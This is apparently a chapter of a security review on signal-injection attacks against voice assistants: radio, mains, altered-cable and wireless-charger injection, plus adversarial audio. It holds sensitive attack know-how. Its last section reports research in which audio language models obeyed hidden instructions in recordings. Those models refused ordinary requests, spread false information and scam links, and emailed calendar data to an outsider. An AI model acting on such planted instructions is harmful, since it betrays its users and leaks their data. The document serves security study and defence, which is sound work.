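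### Radio waves that bring sound out

*Injected and Leaked*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, describes an attack that extracts sound from a device instead of injecting it. The researchers, from two universities in Guangzhou and Hong Kong, call it InjectEave. They aim a steady radio wave that carries no speech at a device, and the device sends back a radio wave that carries the sound already in its circuits.

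The leak comes from 2*sv*, the part of the amplifier's squared output that mixes the real audio signal *s* with the interfering wave *v*. This part is useless for inserting speech, but it is a radio wave whose strength follows the sound, so the device's wiring can radiate it. Audio alone varies too slowly for the wiring to radiate it well. The leak should double if either the sound or the injected wave doubles, and the researchers' measurements came close to that.

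In headphones, *s* is whatever the wearer is listening to, so on a call an eavesdropper hears the other person. The wearer's own voice is much harder to recover, because a microphone's weak signal leaks far less. Encrypting the call doesn't prevent this eavesdropping, because the sound leaks after the device has decoded it.

The paper lists eleven devices: headphones, a desk phone, fans and lamps. This includes one pair of Sony headphones twice, with two different laptops, and the project's page, InjectEave's *A New Class of Injection-Induced EM Side Channels*, lists ten. The fans and lamps revealed only their speed and brightness. The range with the standard equipment varied from 1 metre for Apple earbuds on an iPhone to 6 metres for two wireless headphones and a fan.

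Those ranges overstate how far away an attacker could follow a conversation. The researchers set them at the point where they could still detect a steady test tone from the headphones in 5 of 30 trials, and speech needs a much cleaner signal. With one of the headphones rated at 6 metres, they recovered only 4.4 per cent of the words at 5 metres. Through 30 centimetres of concrete, they picked up intelligible speech from headphones a little over a metre away. At a playback volume typical of a private business conversation, the word error rate was about 22 per cent.

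The best-known result is eavesdropping from up to 30 metres away. CyberInsider reported it as intelligible speech, while the headline of Amir (2026), *Researchers can make headphones leak audio through a wall*, in TechRadar, included the warning that the claim had "a few caveats". The main caveat is that the result comes from a separate experiment on two models of wireless headphones, in which the researchers added an amplifier and raised the transmitted power from about 0.06 watts to 10. They describe the result as audible speech information and give no word error rate. By the paper's formula, that much extra power should increase a range of 6 metres to about 21, so the researchers may have judged the 6-metre and 30-metre ranges by different standards.

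The InjectEave project page describes any device with nonlinear components as "potentially exposed". The evidence for this claim, which covers almost all electronics, comes from ten products whose ranges differed by a factor of six. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturers but had received no reply by the time they published.

The paper also describes a case study, separate from the 30-metre experiment, in which the researchers listened to a telephone call and altered it. They tested one model of internet-connected desk phone, 50 centimetres from their equipment and behind a 20-centimetre office wall. The equipment first recovered the voice of the person at the other end of the line. A voice-cloning program then produced a false remark in that voice, and a second radio signal, at 10 watts, put it into the victim's headset. In one example on the project page, a boss tells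 an employee to quote a client 5 million, and the false voice adds that the figure should be 8 million.

This second step is the familiar kind of signal injection, but it targets the phone's output. A person heard the false speech, and no voice assistant was involved. The researchers mention a series of trials but don't give their number or a success rate. They compared the injected voice with the real one on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1 and found an average difference of 0.071, but they report no test of whether listeners believed the injected voice. An employee who hears the price jump by 3 million can ask the boss to repeat it, but the equipment might forge that answer too.

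## Interference that arrives through the mains and the charger

The 2015 radio attack needed a headset and high power. Sending the interference through electrical wiring offered a way to avoid both. Wiring runs into almost every room, people leave phones plugged in for hours, and wires carry interference along their length instead of letting it spread in all directions.

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi had already used the mains to send messages to malicious software on a computer. Interference on the supply changed the temperature reading inside the computer, and the software could read the message from those changes. In their 2018 paper, they examined whether the same wiring could carry a spoken command into a charging phone. They tested a Samsung Galaxy Nexus with Android 4.3, Google's assistant of the time and Samsung's own charger so that they could compare the results with their radio attack.

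### From the charging port to the microphone

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi cite teardowns showing that the iPhone 6s, Samsung Galaxy S8 and Nexus 9 tablet, like the Galaxy Nexus, have their charging port next to the microphone chip. They consider two routes that interference could take across the short gap between port and chip.

Crosstalk is one way the interference could reach the microphone. A rapidly changing voltage on one conductor creates electric and magnetic fields, which induce a smaller voltage in nearby conductors that it doesn't touch. The metal parts of the charging port would act as a tiny transmitter and the microphone's wiring as the receiver.

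The other route is through the supply and ground lines that the port and the microphone circuit may share. A rapidly changing current through an imperfect ground line makes the line's voltage fluctuate, much as the voltage of the microphone lid did in Fokkens and colleagues' smart speaker. The microphone circuit measures its signal against that ground, so a fluctuation of a few millivolts would be larger than the signal from ordinary speech.

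Kasmi and Lopes Esteves described the earlier part of the path in more detail in *Electromagnetic Threats for Information Security*, a talk at a hacker congress in December 2017. They said that when the phone was charging from a computer, the interference passed through the computer's grounding and along the shield of the USB cable, the metal layer meant to keep interference out. They described the last step as crosstalk, but their paper, published four months later, treats both routes as possible.

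They also left open whether the phone's audio input or the small amplifier inside the microphone chip turned the interference into audio. The answer matters for digital microphones, which send numbers to the phone instead of a weak voltage. If the phone's audio input is responsible, digital microphones should be much harder to attack this way. If the amplifier is responsible, the false speech is already in the signal when the chip converts it to numbers.

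### What the wiring does to speech

A voice command sent through house wiring, a charger and a cable might be too distorted for an assistant to understand. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi tested this by comparing the sound they put in with the sound the phone recorded, treating everything in between as a black box.

In the first tests, the researchers disconnected the charger and cable from the mains so that the wires carried only the test signal. They then repeated the measurements on a live supply with other appliances plugged in. The recording contained mains hum at 50 Hz and its multiples, along with other noise, and the injected sound was slightly weaker. The researchers thought the equipment connecting their signal to the mains might have caused the loss, or the other appliances might have absorbed some of the energy.

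Neither effect was serious. Sound between about 100 and 17,000 hertz, a range that covers nearly all the energy in speech, came through with little loss. The interference also got past the charger's transformer and interference filter. When an audience member at the 2017 talk asked about shielded cables, Kasmi and Lopes Esteves said they had tried several USB cables and several unmodified chargers, with little difference to the audio.

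### Three ways to charge a phone

The researchers then injected wake words and commands in three situations, with the assistant set to listen at all times. In the first, the phone charges from an ordinary wall charger, and the interference enters the wiring somewhere else. In the second, the phone charges from a computer's USB port, so the interference also has to get past the computer's power supply, ideally without disturbing the computer, since a disturbance might alert the owner. In the third, the attacker has tampered with the charger itself, such as a public charging point at an airport, which leaves the fewest obstacles between the attacker and the phone. The researchers simulated such a charger by putting interference directly onto the USB cable of a phone that was charging normally.

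The attack worked in every configuration tested, with about half a watt. It reached phones more than 10 and up to 30 metres away along the wiring. The radio attack had needed 400 times as much power to reach a phone 4 metres away.

The paper reports a success probability "close to 99 %" for 20 trials in each configuration. Twenty trials can produce a rate of 95 or 100 per cent but not 99, so the figure must combine several configurations. The paper lists ten, for a total of 200 trials, so a 99 per cent rate would mean two failures. It does not report where the failures occurred or how often the attack succeeded at 30 metres.

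In six of the ten configurations, the interference entered at a wall socket, and in three at an extension lead or something plugged into it. Only one represented the tampered charger, so the evidence for that situation comes from 20 trials. Even if all 20 succeeded, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

Lopes Esteves and Kasmi describe an interference source small enough to fit in a plug-in adapter that carries network data over the mains. But in their survey of how practical published attacks are, Xiao and colleagues class the 2018 equipment as backpack-sized and estimate that it costs $1,000 to $5,000.

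The mains attack threatens phones that stay in one place indoors, whereas the radio attack targeted people carrying phones with headsets. The attacker needs access to a socket, extension lead or charger on the same supply as the phone, which rules out most strangers in a private home but not in a hotel, office or airport. Charging can also make a phone easier to command, because one assistant setting at the time made it listen whenever it was charging, even if locked.

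### How far the result generalises

All the reported successes come from one phone model, the Samsung Galaxy Nexus, which was released in 2011 and received its last Android version, 4.3, in 2013. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi write early in the paper that their material applies straightforwardly to any other device. They are more careful in their conclusion, where they refer to "a specific model" and suggest using the same set-up to find out whether other phones are vulnerable. The method may well work on other phones, but not necessarily with the same success rate.

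Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the mains experiment on a newer phone. The 2018 study is the only one in its row of the attack table in Xiao and colleagues' survey, which appeared at a security conference in February 2026.

Other experiments support parts of the chain. In 2019, Giechaskiel and colleagues showed that a smartphone would carry out commands injected as interference into its microphone circuit, but they injected the signal by wire, without a charger or the mains. Later researchers used interference on charging cables to create false touches on touchscreens, which suggests that interference can enter a device through the cable. The step from the charging port to the microphone lacks independent confirmation.

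It is also unclear how a building's wiring and appliances affect the attack. The researchers used a wiring layout they considered typical, with a selection of appliances connected, but did not study the effect of adding or removing one. In a real home, the electrical load on the wiring changes throughout the day as people use kettles, televisions and other appliances. The researchers call for more work on how different supply networks affect the attack.

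An attacker also has to match the signal to both the phone and the power network, which is why Kasmi and Lopes Esteves told their audience that these are "highly targeted attacks". Xiao and colleagues agree that attacks through wiring generally require advance knowledge of how the target responds. The researchers in 2018 had the phone in their laboratory and could measure it first. An attacker who did not know which phone was charging at the other end of the building would probably do much worse than 99 per cent.

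Lopes Esteves and Kasmi reported their findings to Samsung and Google before publication, and neither company objected to the paper's release. The paper does not mention a fix. By then, a fix for the Galaxy Nexus would have helped few people. It would have been more useful for both companies to find out whether their current phones had the same weakness, but neither is known to have published an answer.

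### A signal on the ground wire

*PowerRadio* (2025), by Jiang, Ji and colleagues, is the most detailed later work on interference through building wiring. The researchers used a different conductor, the ground wire, to change sensor readings. Many sockets have this wire, which connects the metal cases of appliances to the earth for safety and so links sockets throughout a building.

They chose it because of how devices protect themselves. A voltage regulator keeps the difference between a device's supply and its ground steady, so it smooths out interference that changes this difference. If the supply and the ground rise and fall together, the difference stays the same and the regulator does not correct the interference. Engineers call this shared movement a common-mode signal, and a change in the difference between two wires a differential-mode signal.

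Jiang and colleagues explain in two stages how a common-mode signal causes harm, even though an amplifier also responds to a difference and so should not amplify it. First, the ground wire inside the device acts as an antenna and passes the interference to the signal wire beside it. Second, the two wires respond slightly differently because no circuit is perfectly symmetrical. For instance, components differ from their stated values, and designers rarely lay out both sides identically.

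If the interference moves the ground by 1 volt and the signal wire by 1.003 volts, the 3-millivolt difference is three times a typical microphone signal. The amplifier's nonlinearity can then recover any voice the interference carries, as it does with interference that arrives by radio.

This could explain the second route in the 2018 study, in which the port and the microphone circuit share a ground. It does not confirm that route, because Jiang and colleagues did not test any phone's built-in microphone.

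The researchers also tested seven microphone modules, small circuit boards that engineers build into other equipment, among the 17 sensors in their main experiment. They fed the interference into the ground of the board that controlled each module, rather than through a wall socket, and all seven produced false readings. The change in output ranged from 9 per cent to 7,700 per cent. The largest figure is so high mainly because that module's normal output was almost zero. The researchers attribute the strong resistance of the least affected module to its short signal wires and an amplifier that rejects common-mode signals well.

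The researchers introduced speech in the second set of tests, which used seven desktop microphones from different brands. They ran each recording through speech recognition software and counted the single-character changes needed to correct the transcript. Five microphones gave a perfect transcript, one needed a single correction, and one needed 13. Four of the microphones were plugged into a phone, which was used only to play back the injected sound.

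The injected phrases were mostly public announcements such as "Attention, please", although the researchers call them voice commands, and no voice assistant had to act on them. When eight phrases were tested on a broadcast system, transcription software got five exactly right. The transcript of "Fire alarm activated" needed seven corrections in 20 characters, and that of "Flight will arrive at platform" needed 13 in 30. A listener might still understand those announcements, but at that error rate an assistant could easily mistake one command for another.

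For ethical reasons, Jiang and colleagues injected interference into a model of a household system rather than a live public supply. The model had a battery-backed power source, circuit breakers, several thicknesses of cable and appliances such as a fan, a smart speaker and light bulbs. The phrase "Attention, please" came through correctly in every arrangement, including one that represented sockets in different rooms. It also did so over 0.5, 5, 10 and 15 metres of wire, with no clear decline in quality. However, they wound the extra wire up behind the model, so this test shows the effect of path length more than the effect of a whole house's branching wiring.

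*PowerRadio* presents its 15-metre range as an advance on earlier work and gives 3 metres as the range of previous wireless attacks on microphones. It cites the 2018 study by Lopes Esteves and Kasmi for that figure, but the attack in that study was not wireless and reached 30 metres, twice *PowerRadio*'s range. The new contributions of *PowerRadio* are its analysis of the ground wire and the number of different sensors tested.

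Its equipment was also less portable. Xiao and colleagues class it as a fixed installation costing $5,000 to $10,000. Jiang and colleagues imagine attackers reaching the ground wire through an outdoor socket, which they say building rules typically require at the front and back of a house. That might work against a desktop microphone or a security camera with a grounded power supply. But many phone chargers have only two working pins and no ground connection, so the ground wire does not lead directly to the phone. A phone charging from a grounded desktop computer is a more likely target, and Kasmi and Lopes Esteves had already described interference taking that path in 2017.

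### What immunity tests leave out

A phone can pass its electromagnetic compatibility tests and still obey injected speech, because the tests are meant for accidental interference. The usual international test for interference on cables, IEC 61000-4-6, covers the disturbances that radio transmitters induce in wiring. The tester applies a disturbance of a set strength, modulated by one steady tone, and checks that the product still performs as it should. This resembles voice injection, since a vulnerable microphone circuit could turn the disturbance into an audible whistle, but a whistle does not wake an assistant. If the unwanted sound is within the limit for the product, the phone passes, even though the same circuit might let through a voice. A phone that obeys false speech also hasn't malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because the assistant is meant to carry out commands.

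An attacker can also choose the interference's strength, waveform and point of entry. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi want makers of devices for critical uses to distrust analog and power connections, as programmers already distrust outside input.

Turning that principle into a standard test would be difficult. Kasmi and Lopes Esteves said that the effects of interference depend on everything from a single chip to the layout of a building, so predicting every weakness would require an enormous number of trials. Results from a few set-ups are hard to reproduce and generalise.

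Xiao and colleagues point out that makers test sensors mostly for accuracy, with the signals they are meant to measure, and that data sheets do not record how sensors respond to anything else. They do not think every unintended response needs a remedy. A designer should first consider whether the sensor can respond to a given signal, and then whether the response is strong enough for an attacker to use. By that standard, the path from a phone's charging port to its microphone deserves a test, because on at least one phone it carried commands that the assistant obeyed.

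## Altered charging cables and wireless chargers

In the 2018 mains experiment, interference had to leak from a phone's charging port into the microphone circuit beside it. An attacker who can replace the charging cable doesn't need this leak, because a modern phone's charging port is also its headset socket. Wireless charging needs no cable, but it exposes the phone to a strong magnetic field that extends well beyond the charging coil.

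### A cable that registers as a headset

When phone makers removed the headphone socket, they moved its function into the charging port. Apple's Lightning port and the USB-C port on most other phones can carry power and headset sound at the same time. For *GhostTalk*, Wang and colleagues altered a charging cable so that the phone charged as usual but also detected a headset with a microphone. They then applied a voltage that followed a speech waveform to the microphone connection.

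The radio and mains attacks depend on an amplifier that accidentally recovers speech from a carrier signal. The altered cable uses no carrier, so nothing has to be demodulated. Its voltage varies at the frequencies of speech, on a connection meant to bring speech into the phone. The phone's own microphone circuit may not be involved. For example, Android Open Source Project's *USB-C-to-analog audio adapter*, a specification for makers of headset adapters, allows only adapters that convert between digital and analog sound themselves, so the phone receives sound that is already digital.

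The attack is therefore closer to impersonating an accessory than to interference. Shielding the phone's microphone or filtering out radio frequencies would not stop it, because the phone receives an ordinary audio signal from a fake headset through the usual input.

The cable could also start the assistant without the wake word. On many phones, pressing a button on a wired headset starts the assistant even when the phone is locked, unless the owner has turned that option off. Lopes Esteves and Kasmi had imitated the button press by radio in 2015, and Wang and colleagues imitated it through the cable. This bypassed speaker verification, because the phones checked the voice only at the wake word and then accepted commands from anyone.

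Wang and colleagues tested nine phones from Apple, Google, Samsung, Huawei and Xiaomi, using Siri on the two iPhones and Google Assistant on the rest. They injected 20 commands of three to eight words, in a computer-generated voice, and repeated the experiment ten times. The success rate was 100 per cent on every phone. This is more plausible than a perfect score in a radio experiment, because the signal takes the same path as a real headset's. The injected speech was clear, with an average power between about 35 and 150 times that of the noise.

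On their project page, Wang and colleagues write that every smartphone with a Lightning or USB-C port is vulnerable. Their tests can't establish this, because they covered only nine models and no software newer than iOS 14.5 and Android 11.

Background noise did not affect the cable attack, which succeeded every time when the researchers played recorded conversation near an iPhone X. They compared it with a replay attack, in which a second phone 30 centimetres away played the commands aloud at full volume. The replay attack also always worked when the noise was below 30 decibels, but it became much less reliable above 45 decibels and failed completely above 55, which is still quieter than most conversations.

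Room noise can drown out false speech that interference adds to the built-in microphone's signal. A phone that takes its audio input from a headset does not use that microphone, so the signal contains no room noise.

### Hearing the assistant's answer

A headset carries sound in both directions. With the altered cable attached, the phone sent the assistant's replies to the false headset instead of the loudspeaker, so the owner heard nothing and the attacker could listen. Google's speech-to-text service recognised about 95 per cent of the words in speech that Wang and colleagues captured this way, the same share as in a recording made beside the phone in a quiet room.

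The altered cable lets an attacker hear the assistant's answers, whereas most attackers who inject commands get no answer and have to guess whether a command worked. The attacker could ask the assistant for the owner's home address and use it in the next command, hold a telephone conversation in a copy of the owner's voice, or request a verification code by phone and listen to it. With a wireless link in the altered equipment, the attacker does not have to be nearby.

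The researchers assume that the owner isn't using the phone, for example because it's in a bag with a rented power bank. An owner who looks at the screen might notice that the assistant is active. Some phones, including the Huawei Honor 10 in the tests, also display a message when they detect a headset.

Wang and colleagues tested whether injected speech could deceive someone on a call. They asked 20 volunteers to compare ten pairs of recordings, each containing natural speech and the same speech after injection. In 150 of the 200 comparisons, the volunteers said the recordings were indistinguishable. In the other 50, they reported hearing a difference but picked out the injected recording only 30 times, barely more than the 25 expected from guessing. They said 32 of those 50 answers were guesses.

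The paper summarises this as 15 per cent accuracy, or 30 correct answers out of 200. That looks worse than chance because three quarters of the answers did not name a recording. The test still supports the claim that the cable adds little audible distortion, but it doesn't show that a cloned voice would convince the owner's family, because the volunteers compared real human speech before and after injection. The injected speech also got past three software liveness detectors, at rates that varied with the detector and with how the researchers prepared the sound.

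*GhostTalk* also describes a way to eavesdrop through ordinary cables without injecting anything. When a phone's battery is nearly full, the charging current rises and falls with the power its loudspeaker uses. At full volume, software used these changes to identify about 92 per cent of spoken digits on eight of the nine phones, but only 36 per cent on the ninth. At half volume, accuracy was about 35 per cent on the three phones tested.

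### Permission for new accessories

Some phones now require their owner's approval before they communicate with an unfamiliar accessory. According to Apple's *Allow USB and other accessories to connect to your iPhone or iPad*, a locked iPhone does not communicate with a new accessory until the owner unlocks the phone, though the phone still charges from a power adapter. The accessory then stays connected after the phone locks again. If the same rule covers a cable that registers as a headset, it would protect a phone that stayed locked, but not one whose owner plugged in a rented power bank and then unlocked the phone to check a message.

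Owners can choose a stricter or looser setting. TidBITS's *Juice Jacking Protection Setting Broken in iOS 26* lists four, from asking every time to always allowing the connection, and reports a bug in iOS 26.0.1 that fixed some devices on the loosest one. ("Juice jacking" is an attack on a phone through a public charger. TidBITS knew of no reported cases outside research.)

*ChoiceJacking* (Draschbacher, Maar and colleagues, 2025) describes new ways to compromise mobile devices through malicious chargers. All but one of the affected companies acknowledged the attacks, and Apple, Google, Samsung and Xiaomi were among those preparing fixes. The attacks gain access to data and do not inject voice commands, so the fixes may not affect a device that poses as a headset.

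### Magnetic fields from a charging pad

A coil in a wireless charger produces a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which a second coil in the phone turns into electric current. Although the charger has no data wires or headset connection, its field can also induce small voltages in any other conductor it reaches, including a microphone's wiring.

In *Inducing Wireless Chargers to Voice Out for Inaudible Command Attacks*, Dai, An and Yang (2023) investigated whether those voltages could carry speech. Phones have a sheet of ferrite, a magnetic material, behind the charging coil to protect their electronics. In the researchers' simulations of an iPhone 13 and an Apple Watch, the sheet kept the field out of the area behind it but pushed it towards the edges, where the microphones are. The microphones' shields and filters gave little protection because they were designed for radio waves of much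 higher frequency.

Smart speakers obeyed radio commands in 2021 and 2023, so Dai and colleagues' further claim that such shields have completely disabled the earlier radio attacks is too strong.

Dai and colleagues tested two versions of their attack:

- In HeartwormAttack, malicious software in the charger makes the strength of its charging field follow a voice. The microphone's amplifier has to demodulate this field, as with radio.
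- In ParasiteAttack, a separate pad on top of the charger draws power from it and produces a second field that varies at the rate of speech. This requires no demodulation. It is still interference, unlike the false headset, because the speech enters wiring that should not be receiving it.

### A microphone without its transducer

A coil that carries a strong alternating current can vibrate and hum. A recording of the injected signal would therefore not prove that the magnetic field had caused it, because the microphone might have picked up a faint sound from the coil.

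To rule this out, Dai and colleagues used a MEMS microphone to record a tone that swept through the range of human hearing, played once through a loudspeaker and once through a charging coil. The tone appeared in both recordings. When they removed the microphone's transducer and repeated the test, only the coil's tone appeared. The microphone could not pick up sound without its transducer, so the magnetic field must have induced the signal in the remaining circuit.

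A second experiment tested where the field enters a microphone. The researchers built one from a separate transducer, amplifier and converter, joined by two wires. When they wrapped everything in ferrite, the recording contained no tone. They then exposed the transducer, the amplifier and each wire in turn, and the tone appeared every time.

This finding is compatible with Abdullah and colleagues' view that the amplifier's input is the critical entry point, because the two concern different signals. The tone from the coil already varied at audible rates, so any exposed wire before the converter could pick it up in usable form. Abdullah and colleagues considered a high-frequency carrier, which the amplifier has to demodulate.

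Dai and colleagues also tested whether the amplifier demodulates the signal. They sent the sweeping tone on a carrier in the charger's normal range, and the microphone recorded it. When they bypassed the amplifier, the tone disappeared. They take this as full proof that the amplifier is responsible. It is good evidence, but bypassing the amplifier also removes its amplification, so a weak signal demodulated elsewhere might have been lost too. The transducer experiment doesn't have this ambiguity, because the magnetic signal was still there after the transducer was removed.

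### Results for 17 devices

The main test covered eight phones, three watches, three tablets and three microphone modules, with six speech systems: Siri, Samsung's Bixby, Google's speech-to-text service and the assistants of three Chinese phone brands. Dai and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the system recognised a short wake phrase. They tried 15, 30 and 50 watts and recorded the lowest power that worked for each device, but did not give success rates as percentages.

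| Devices | Add-on pad | Altered charger |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi V9 Pro, Huawei Mate 20 Pro, Honor V30 Pro, iPhone 8, Galaxy Watch 4, Huawei GT2 Pro watch, iPad (6th generation), three microphone modules | 15 W | 15 W |
| Xiaomi V11, Apple Watch 7 | 15 W | 30 W |
| iPad mini 6 | 15 W | 50 W |
| iPad Air 4 | 50 W | 50 W |
| iPhone 11, iPhone 12, Samsung Galaxy S21 | 50 W | No success |

The attacks succeeded in 31 of the 34 combinations. The pad worked on every device, as the researchers had already reported in a short demonstration paper, *Inducing Wireless Chargers to Voice Out* (2022), but it had to be less than a centimetre away. The altered charger worked on the phones at 2 to 5 centimetres.

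The three failures were all on fairly recent, expensive phones, and the researchers attribute the failures to better packaging and shielding. Those phones also needed 50 watts before the pad worked, while the default in the charging standard the researchers followed is 15 watts. The table gives little support to the paper's claim that devices without wireless charging are more vulnerable. None of the three iPads can charge wirelessly, yet two of them needed 50 watts for the altered charger to work, while most of the phones and watches on which it succeeded needed only 15.

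The paper gives the average minimum power as 23.2 watts for the pad and 28.2 watts for the altered charger. The second figure looks like an arithmetic error, since the charger's 14 successes in the table average about 22 watts. The pad averaged 17.5 watts on those same 14 devices, so it does need less power, as the researchers conclude.

In a separate test, Google's software transcribed the injected speech in real settings. With the pad, it recognised all the words in a library, 85 per cent in a café and 21 per cent on a bus. With the altered charger, it recognised all the words in the library, 44 per cent in the café and none on the bus. The microphone was still picking up sound from the room, so noise disrupted these attacks in a way that it did not disrupt the attack using the altered cable.

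Distance is a stricter limit. Far from a coil, doubling the distance cuts the magnetic field to about an eighth. With the altered charger, the strength of the injected speech depends on the square of the field, so it drops to about one sixty-fourth, compared with a quarter for radio in open space. A phone across the room from an altered charger is therefore in little danger.

Dai and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker would often need the owner's voice. They assume a hidden microphone near the charger could record the wake phrase, or enough speech for software to clone the voice. They also describe their attack as aimless because it sends commands without receiving the assistant's answers.

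### Through the pad's power supply

A year later, *VoltSchemer* (Zhan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could exploit a charging pad by interfering with its power supply, without altering the pad or placing anything on it.

A charging pad receives a steady voltage from a power adapter and turns it into an alternating current in its coil. The strength of that current depends on the supply voltage. If the supply varies as *V*(1 + *m* sin *ωt*), then in Zhan and colleagues' analysis the current in the coil is proportional to

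(1 + *m* sin *ωt*) sin *Ωt*

This has the same form as the modulated carrier in the square-law calculation, where *Ω* is now the frequency of the charging field and *m* is the size of the variation in the supply, so the pad acts as a transmitter.

Chargers smooth their power supply, but this mainly removes fast noise and lets variations at speech frequencies through almost unchanged. Zhan and colleagues estimate that about 30 per cent of a variation at 100,000 cycles a second would reach the coil, compared with 95 per cent at 10,000 and 99 per cent at 1,000.

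The researchers tested nine pads rated at 5 to 15 watts, with an iPhone SE and a Google Pixel 3 XL. They described all nine as top-selling commercial products, although one was a chip maker's evaluation board. Siri and Google Assistant responded to their wake phrases at maximum distances of 3 to 10 centimetres, depending on the pad and the phone. A pad stops supplying power when the phone is more than about 3 centimetres out of place, so the researchers used a separate receiver to keep it running while they measured the longer distances. A phone that is charging normally is therefore always close enough for the attack to work.

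The researchers then tried six commands with every pad and both phones, 108 combinations in all. The commands woke the assistant, called a contact, opened a website, opened an app, played music and took a selfie. All 108 combinations eventually worked, 105 of them with interference too weak to disturb charging. The other three needed interference strong enough that charging sometimes stopped.

For each combination, Zhan and colleagues raised the interference until the command worked and noted the level. They do not say how often the command worked at that level, so their result is not a 97 per cent success rate. For one phone, their chart also gives two different pads identical levels for all six commands, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence.

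*VoltSchemer* and HeartwormAttack both use the charging field itself to carry the speech. The iPhone 11, iPhone 12 and Galaxy S21 resisted HeartwormAttack even at 50 watts, and *VoltSchemer* tested none of these phones. Its results show that the method works on many charging pads, but they give much less evidence of how many phones would act on the commands.

Interference on the power supply could also forge the messages a phone sends to control its charging. Zhan and colleagues used this to overheat a phone and damage objects left on a pad, including a USB drive and a car key. They reported the weaknesses to several chip makers and to the Wireless Power Consortium, which maintains the charging standard.

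As a remedy, the researchers put an additional voltage converter in front of the evaluation board, which reduced the added noise by at least 15 decibels, to less than a fifth of its original voltage. The false speech would shrink by the same factor rather than by its square, because the converter weakens only the variation *m* and leaves the charging field at full strength. The researchers conclude that the converter stops their attacks, but they report only the noise reduction, not a new test with the voice commands. Such a test would be worth doing because some commands had needed very little interference on that board. The converter also adds cost, weight and heat.

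### What the attacker has to reach

The altered cable gives an attacker the most control, because the attacker doesn't need the owner's voice and can hear the replies. However, the owner has to plug that particular cable into the phone. Wang and colleagues imagine an attacker who rents a shared power bank, alters it and returns it for the next customer. A person who uses their own cable avoids the false headset.

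With a wireless charger, the owner only has to put the phone down. HeartwormAttack requires access to the charger's software, and Dai and colleagues assume that an attacker would install the malware during manufacture. Zhan and colleagues consider this impractical, partly because each model of charger would need its own version. Dai and colleagues tested HeartwormAttack on only one development kit, which is little evidence against this objection.

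Anyone who can reach a public charger could leave an add-on pad there. Dai and colleagues tried five commercial chargers, and none detected the pad as a foreign object. They describe the pad as thin enough to pass for a sticker, but their prototype was almost 2 centimetres thick, and they admit that a careful user might find it.

*VoltSchemer* requires a device between the power adapter and the charging pad. Zhan and colleagues argue that people handle a pad every day but rarely inspect its plug, which is plausible in a café or hotel where the adapter sits under a table. The attacker would still need the wake phrase in the owner's voice if the phone checks who is speaking. In their first recording tests, Zhan and colleagues used wake phrases spoken by the phones' owners.

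## How this differs from adversarial audio and other silent attacks

Electrical interference is one of several ways to give a voice assistant a command without its owner noticing. Researchers have done the same with garbled speech, altered music, ultrasound and laser light. Any of these can make a phone place a call its owner didn't request, but they exploit different weaknesses, so a fix for one may not stop another.

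Interference attacks differ most clearly from adversarial audio, which is real sound altered so that a speech recognition model produces words other than those people hear. The microphone captures this sound accurately, but the model transcribes it incorrectly. Injecting a command through interference instead exploits the assumption that a microphone's output began as sound. The model receives an ordinary speech signal and transcribes it correctly, but no such sound reached the microphone.

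### Which part makes the mistake

Let *f*(*x*) stand for the text that a recogniser produces from a recording *x*. An attacker who makes an adversarial example starts with a recording, such as a piece of music, and looks for a change *δ* for which

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = "open the door"

The change has to be large enough to alter the text but small enough that a person still hears only music. In an injection attack, interference adds a false signal *e* to the real sound *s*, and the recogniser produces

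*f*(*s* + *e*) = "open the door"

The two sums have the same form, but *e* is a recognisable copy of somebody saying "open the door", while *δ* alone would sound like noise.

An investigator could therefore tell the attacks apart by listening to what the phone recorded. If the recording contains only music but the door opened, the recogniser made the error. If it contains a clear command, the recogniser worked correctly and the fault occurred before the audio reached it. The speech that Foo Kune and colleagues injected into an internet call in 2013 falls into the second case, because the person at the other end understood it.

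An investigator cannot tell from a recording alone where the signal came from, so they also have to know what reached the microphone. Some attacks resemble adversarial audio in one of these respects and injection in the other.

### From garbled commands to altered music

In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues garbled three phrases to make them hard for people to understand, and played them to an Android phone and an iPhone about three metres away. With background noise in the room, the phones recognised 60 per cent of the garbled commands and 85 per cent of the normal ones.

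Carlini and colleagues also paid people online to transcribe the phrases. People correctly transcribed the garbled versions of "OK Google" and "turn on airplane mode" less than a quarter of the time. They got the garbled "call 911" right about 95 per cent of the time, more often than the normal version, so that command was not hidden. The garbled commands were also loud, at about 88 decibels beside the phones, so anyone in the room would have noticed a noise even without making out the words. When the researchers had full knowledge of a recogniser's internal workings, they could make commands that people did not understand.

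Those sounds were still distorted versions of the spoken command. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) started from unrelated audio, such as music, and made the speech-to-text network DeepSpeech transcribe it as text of their choice. They could also make DeepSpeech transcribe speech as silence. Quartz's *Voice-controlled assistants like Alexa and Siri could be the target of saboteurs* compared the audible change to a little static on a bad phone line. It also noted that the researchers fed the files straight into DeepSpeech without playing them aloud.

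Playing adversarial audio aloud makes the attack harder because the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone all distort the added perturbation, *δ*. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues observed in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) that hidden commands often depended on detailed knowledge of one model and worked only with particular microphones and loudspeakers. They set out to remove both limits.

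Making the sound robust also tends to make it noticeable. People can typically hear attacks that still work when played through a loudspeaker, according to *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026). In a test described in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), researchers played altered versions of 100 spoken sentences through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 78 per cent, compared with 7 per cent for the unaltered sentences. The alterations clearly survived playback, but the error rate measures only how often the recogniser got the original words wrong, not whether it produced a command the attacker had chosen.

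### Hidden instructions for audio language models

An audio language model is a large language model that takes in sound directly instead of working from a transcript. Some of these models can search the web or send email, so a hidden instruction can trigger those actions as well as corrupt a transcript.

In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in recordings that a user might ask a model to analyse, such as a meeting or a song. The attacker in their scenario controls the recording but not the user's request. They tested 13 models and report average success rates of 79 to 96 per cent. The hidden instructions made models refuse ordinary requests, give false information and pass on scam links. Three models with access to tools also downloaded files and emailed calendar entries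 to an outsider.

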